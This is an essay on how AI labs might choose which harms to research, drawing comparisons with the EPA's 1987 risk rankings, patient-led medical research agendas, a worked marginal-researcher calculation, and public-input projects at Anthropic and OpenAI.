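Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in the 2023 *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* that technologists shouldn't decide alone which risks count. They also argued that a technology's safety depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on its design.

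Lazar and Nelson are concerned with which harms get tested. Most people can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but that is only an objection to letting the public design the tests. A bigger difficulty is that a definition of safety broad enough to include everyone's concerns doesn't help a lab choose between them. Even if more people take part in the decision, the lab still has a limited number of researchers.

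### When the EPA compared experts with the public

In 1986 and 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked how well its work matched the risks. About 75 of its managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems for the report *Unfinished Business* (1987). They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and effects on "welfare", such as damage to materials. No problem ranked near the top on all four. Morgenstern (1987) acknowledged in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* that the data were so poor that the rankings reflected expert opinion rather than measurement.

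The table compares some of these rankings with Roper Organization opinion polls from 1984 to 1986, published in EPA Journal (1987), and with Morgenstern's account of where the agency put its effort.

| Problem | Risk according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | medium or low | high | high |
| Pesticide residues on food | high or medium | medium | low |
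| Workers' exposure to chemicals | high for health | medium | low |
| Indoor air pollution | high for health | low | low |
| Global warming | high for ecology and welfare | low | low |

Overall, the agency's effort matched public opinion better than it matched its staff's estimates of risk. But the staff and the public judged different things. The staff deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, the kinds of qualities Slovic found people care about. They also assessed only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. Morgenstern gives industrial water pollution as an example, but says hazardous waste looked low-risk even without a long history of such effort.

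People may have understood hazardous waste better than the mismatch implies. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16% thought they lived close enough to toxic waste for it to threaten their health. They seem to have worried mostly about the danger to other people, as many people do with AI.

Global warming is the best argument against waiting for public alarm. It came last of the 15 problems in the polls, and EPA Journal suggested that its effects seemed distant, its causes were diffuse and few people knew much about it. AI researchers who studied loss of control before most people had heard of it could cite this precedent, although experts being right to warn about global warming doesn't mean their other warnings are correct.

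The study influenced debate before it had much effect on the budget. William Reilly, the new EPA administrator, asked outside scientists to review the study. Their first recommendation, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), was to focus on where the agency could reduce risk the most. In March 1991, EPA Journal (1991) was still discussing whether the science was good enough for such comparisons. That June, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, urged the EPA to move resources towards greater risks.

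GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991) also explained that this was difficult because about a dozen environmental laws, each with its own standards, left the EPA little flexibility. The agency expected costs related to Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion in 2000, although its own staff had ranked those sites as a medium or low risk.

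*Unfinished Business* also became a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections, according to a note on Louisiana State University's law website. Opponents of AI regulation could likewise use a lab's ranking of AI harms to argue against regulating the lowest-ranked ones. Still, labs could act on such a ranking more easily than the EPA could, because few laws govern how they assign their researchers.

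### Patients and medical researchers

Medicine has a similar mismatch. *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer* (Tallon, Chard and Dieppe, 2000) compares research on osteoarthritis of the knee with the research patients wanted. More than 80% of the randomised trials tested drugs, but only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs. Many were more interested in surgery, or in education and ways of coping.

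Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) covered more conditions in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*. They used lists from the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments on those lists, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Commercial incentives probably explain much of the gap, but even in non-commercial trials the share of drugs was about twice that on the lists.

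The alliance has since produced lists for many more conditions. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, now hosts the alliance and has paid for studies of questions from its lists. Drug companies don't have to follow the lists, and an AI lab could ignore a similar one just as easily.

Patients know what it is like to live with a painful knee, and chatbot users have similar experience of made-up facts, flattery and dependence. The medical precedent is therefore a good argument for asking users which of these problems to study. It is a weaker argument for using polls about extinction or long-term unemployment to set research priorities, because nobody has experienced either as a result of AI.

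### Where one more researcher would do the most good

Suppose a lab can hire one more researcher and has to choose which of two harms that person will study. A common, mild harm costs 20 million people $50 each a year, or $1 billion in total. A rare, severe harm has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, an average of $2 billion a year, which is twice the cost of the mild harm.

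But suppose 200 people already work on the severe harm and ten on the mild one. Earlier researchers have probably taken the easiest steps, so one more researcher might reduce the severe harm by 0.1% or the mild one by 0.5%. The table shows how much damage the new researcher would prevent in an average year, and how the answer changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Working on the mild harm | Working on the severe harm | Better choice |
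|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $5 million (0.5%) | $2 million (0.1%) | mild |
| Universities put 100 people on the mild harm | $1.5 million (0.15%) | $2 million (0.1%) | severe |
| A new method makes the severe harm easier to reduce | $5 million (0.5%) | $8 million (0.4%) | severe |
| People count catastrophic damage as three times as bad | $5 million (0.5%) | $6 million (0.1%, tripled) | severe |

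Polls could help only with the last row, because judging how much worse a sudden catastrophe is than many small losses depends on values. Estimating the percentages takes technical judgment and knowledge of who else is working on each harm. The chance of the severe harm matters just as much. If it were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the new researcher would prevent an average of $0.2 million in damage, and working on the mild harm would be the better choice even if people counted catastrophic damage as three times as bad.

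Morgenstern made a similar argument about the EPA. He suspected that the first steps on any problem are the most cost-effective, so new money would do more good on serious risks that the agency had neglected than on lesser ones it was already working on. He admitted that the EPA hadn't done the analysis to confirm this.

The same reasoning strengthens the case for research on human skills, which labs have barely studied. Job loss is one of the public's leading fears, but economists in universities, governments and banks already study it, so the case for assigning many more lab researchers to it is weaker.

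### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

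About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In August 2025, it published a survey comparing the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with most of the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disagreed with.

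These projects influenced how models behave, not what labs research. Someone could vote for a rule against flattery without knowing whether the company had one researcher studying emotional reliance or 50. A lab could adapt the method by showing 200 randomly chosen people its current staffing, letting them question researchers and critics, and asking them to divide 100 research posts among the harms. This would roughly follow Kitcher's procedure, but the company would still choose what information to provide and whether to act on the result.

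### Outside research with lab data

Labs could also concentrate on their models and leave outsiders to study social effects. This works better for power bills and unemployment than for emotional reliance and fraud, because outsiders would need the labs' data to study those.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to three kinds of data on high-risk uses: a log of events with enough statistical noise to hide individual users, records of how the system handled requests, and details of each model's version, training and known limitations. University researchers would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

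Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse to share detailed logs, which could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and so help people sue. Strauss and colleagues therefore want legal protection for companies that share data and for the researchers who use it. They compare this to the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions and can't be sued for doing so in good faith. But those reports go to a government agency that keeps them confidential, so the comparison supports access for regulators better than access for academics who want to publish.

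Strauss and colleagues expect the technical work to be minor, because companies already collect this data and monitoring software uses common formats. Protecting privacy may be harder, because noise added to protect individuals can also hide a rare problem, such as a few dozen users in a crisis. Removing the noise would expose some of the most sensitive conversations people have.

Voluntary cooperation can work, as it did in Transluce's mental-health tests. But a company can withdraw access after an unwelcome result, so outsiders also need a guaranteed right to publish. And access doesn't ensure that anyone will do the research, since universities have also paid little attention to high-risk uses.

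### Public support for work on control

Critics of the labs' focus on catastrophe can no longer assume that the public agrees with them. In the September 2026 polls, most Americans were concerned about human survival and wanted the government to keep AI under human control. These results support the research on control and misuse that labs already do.

The polls don't show that people want more researchers on control than on jobs or deepfakes. People can also support control without supporting the labs' plans. Most people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to slow or halt development, and more safety research wouldn't satisfy them if development continued at the same speed.

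Labs don't need to rewrite their agendas after every alarming month, since experiments suggest that how people rank their fears changes less than how strongly they feel them. But a lab that cites public fear to justify its research on controlling AI can't consistently dismiss the same public's fears about work and false information as uninformed.
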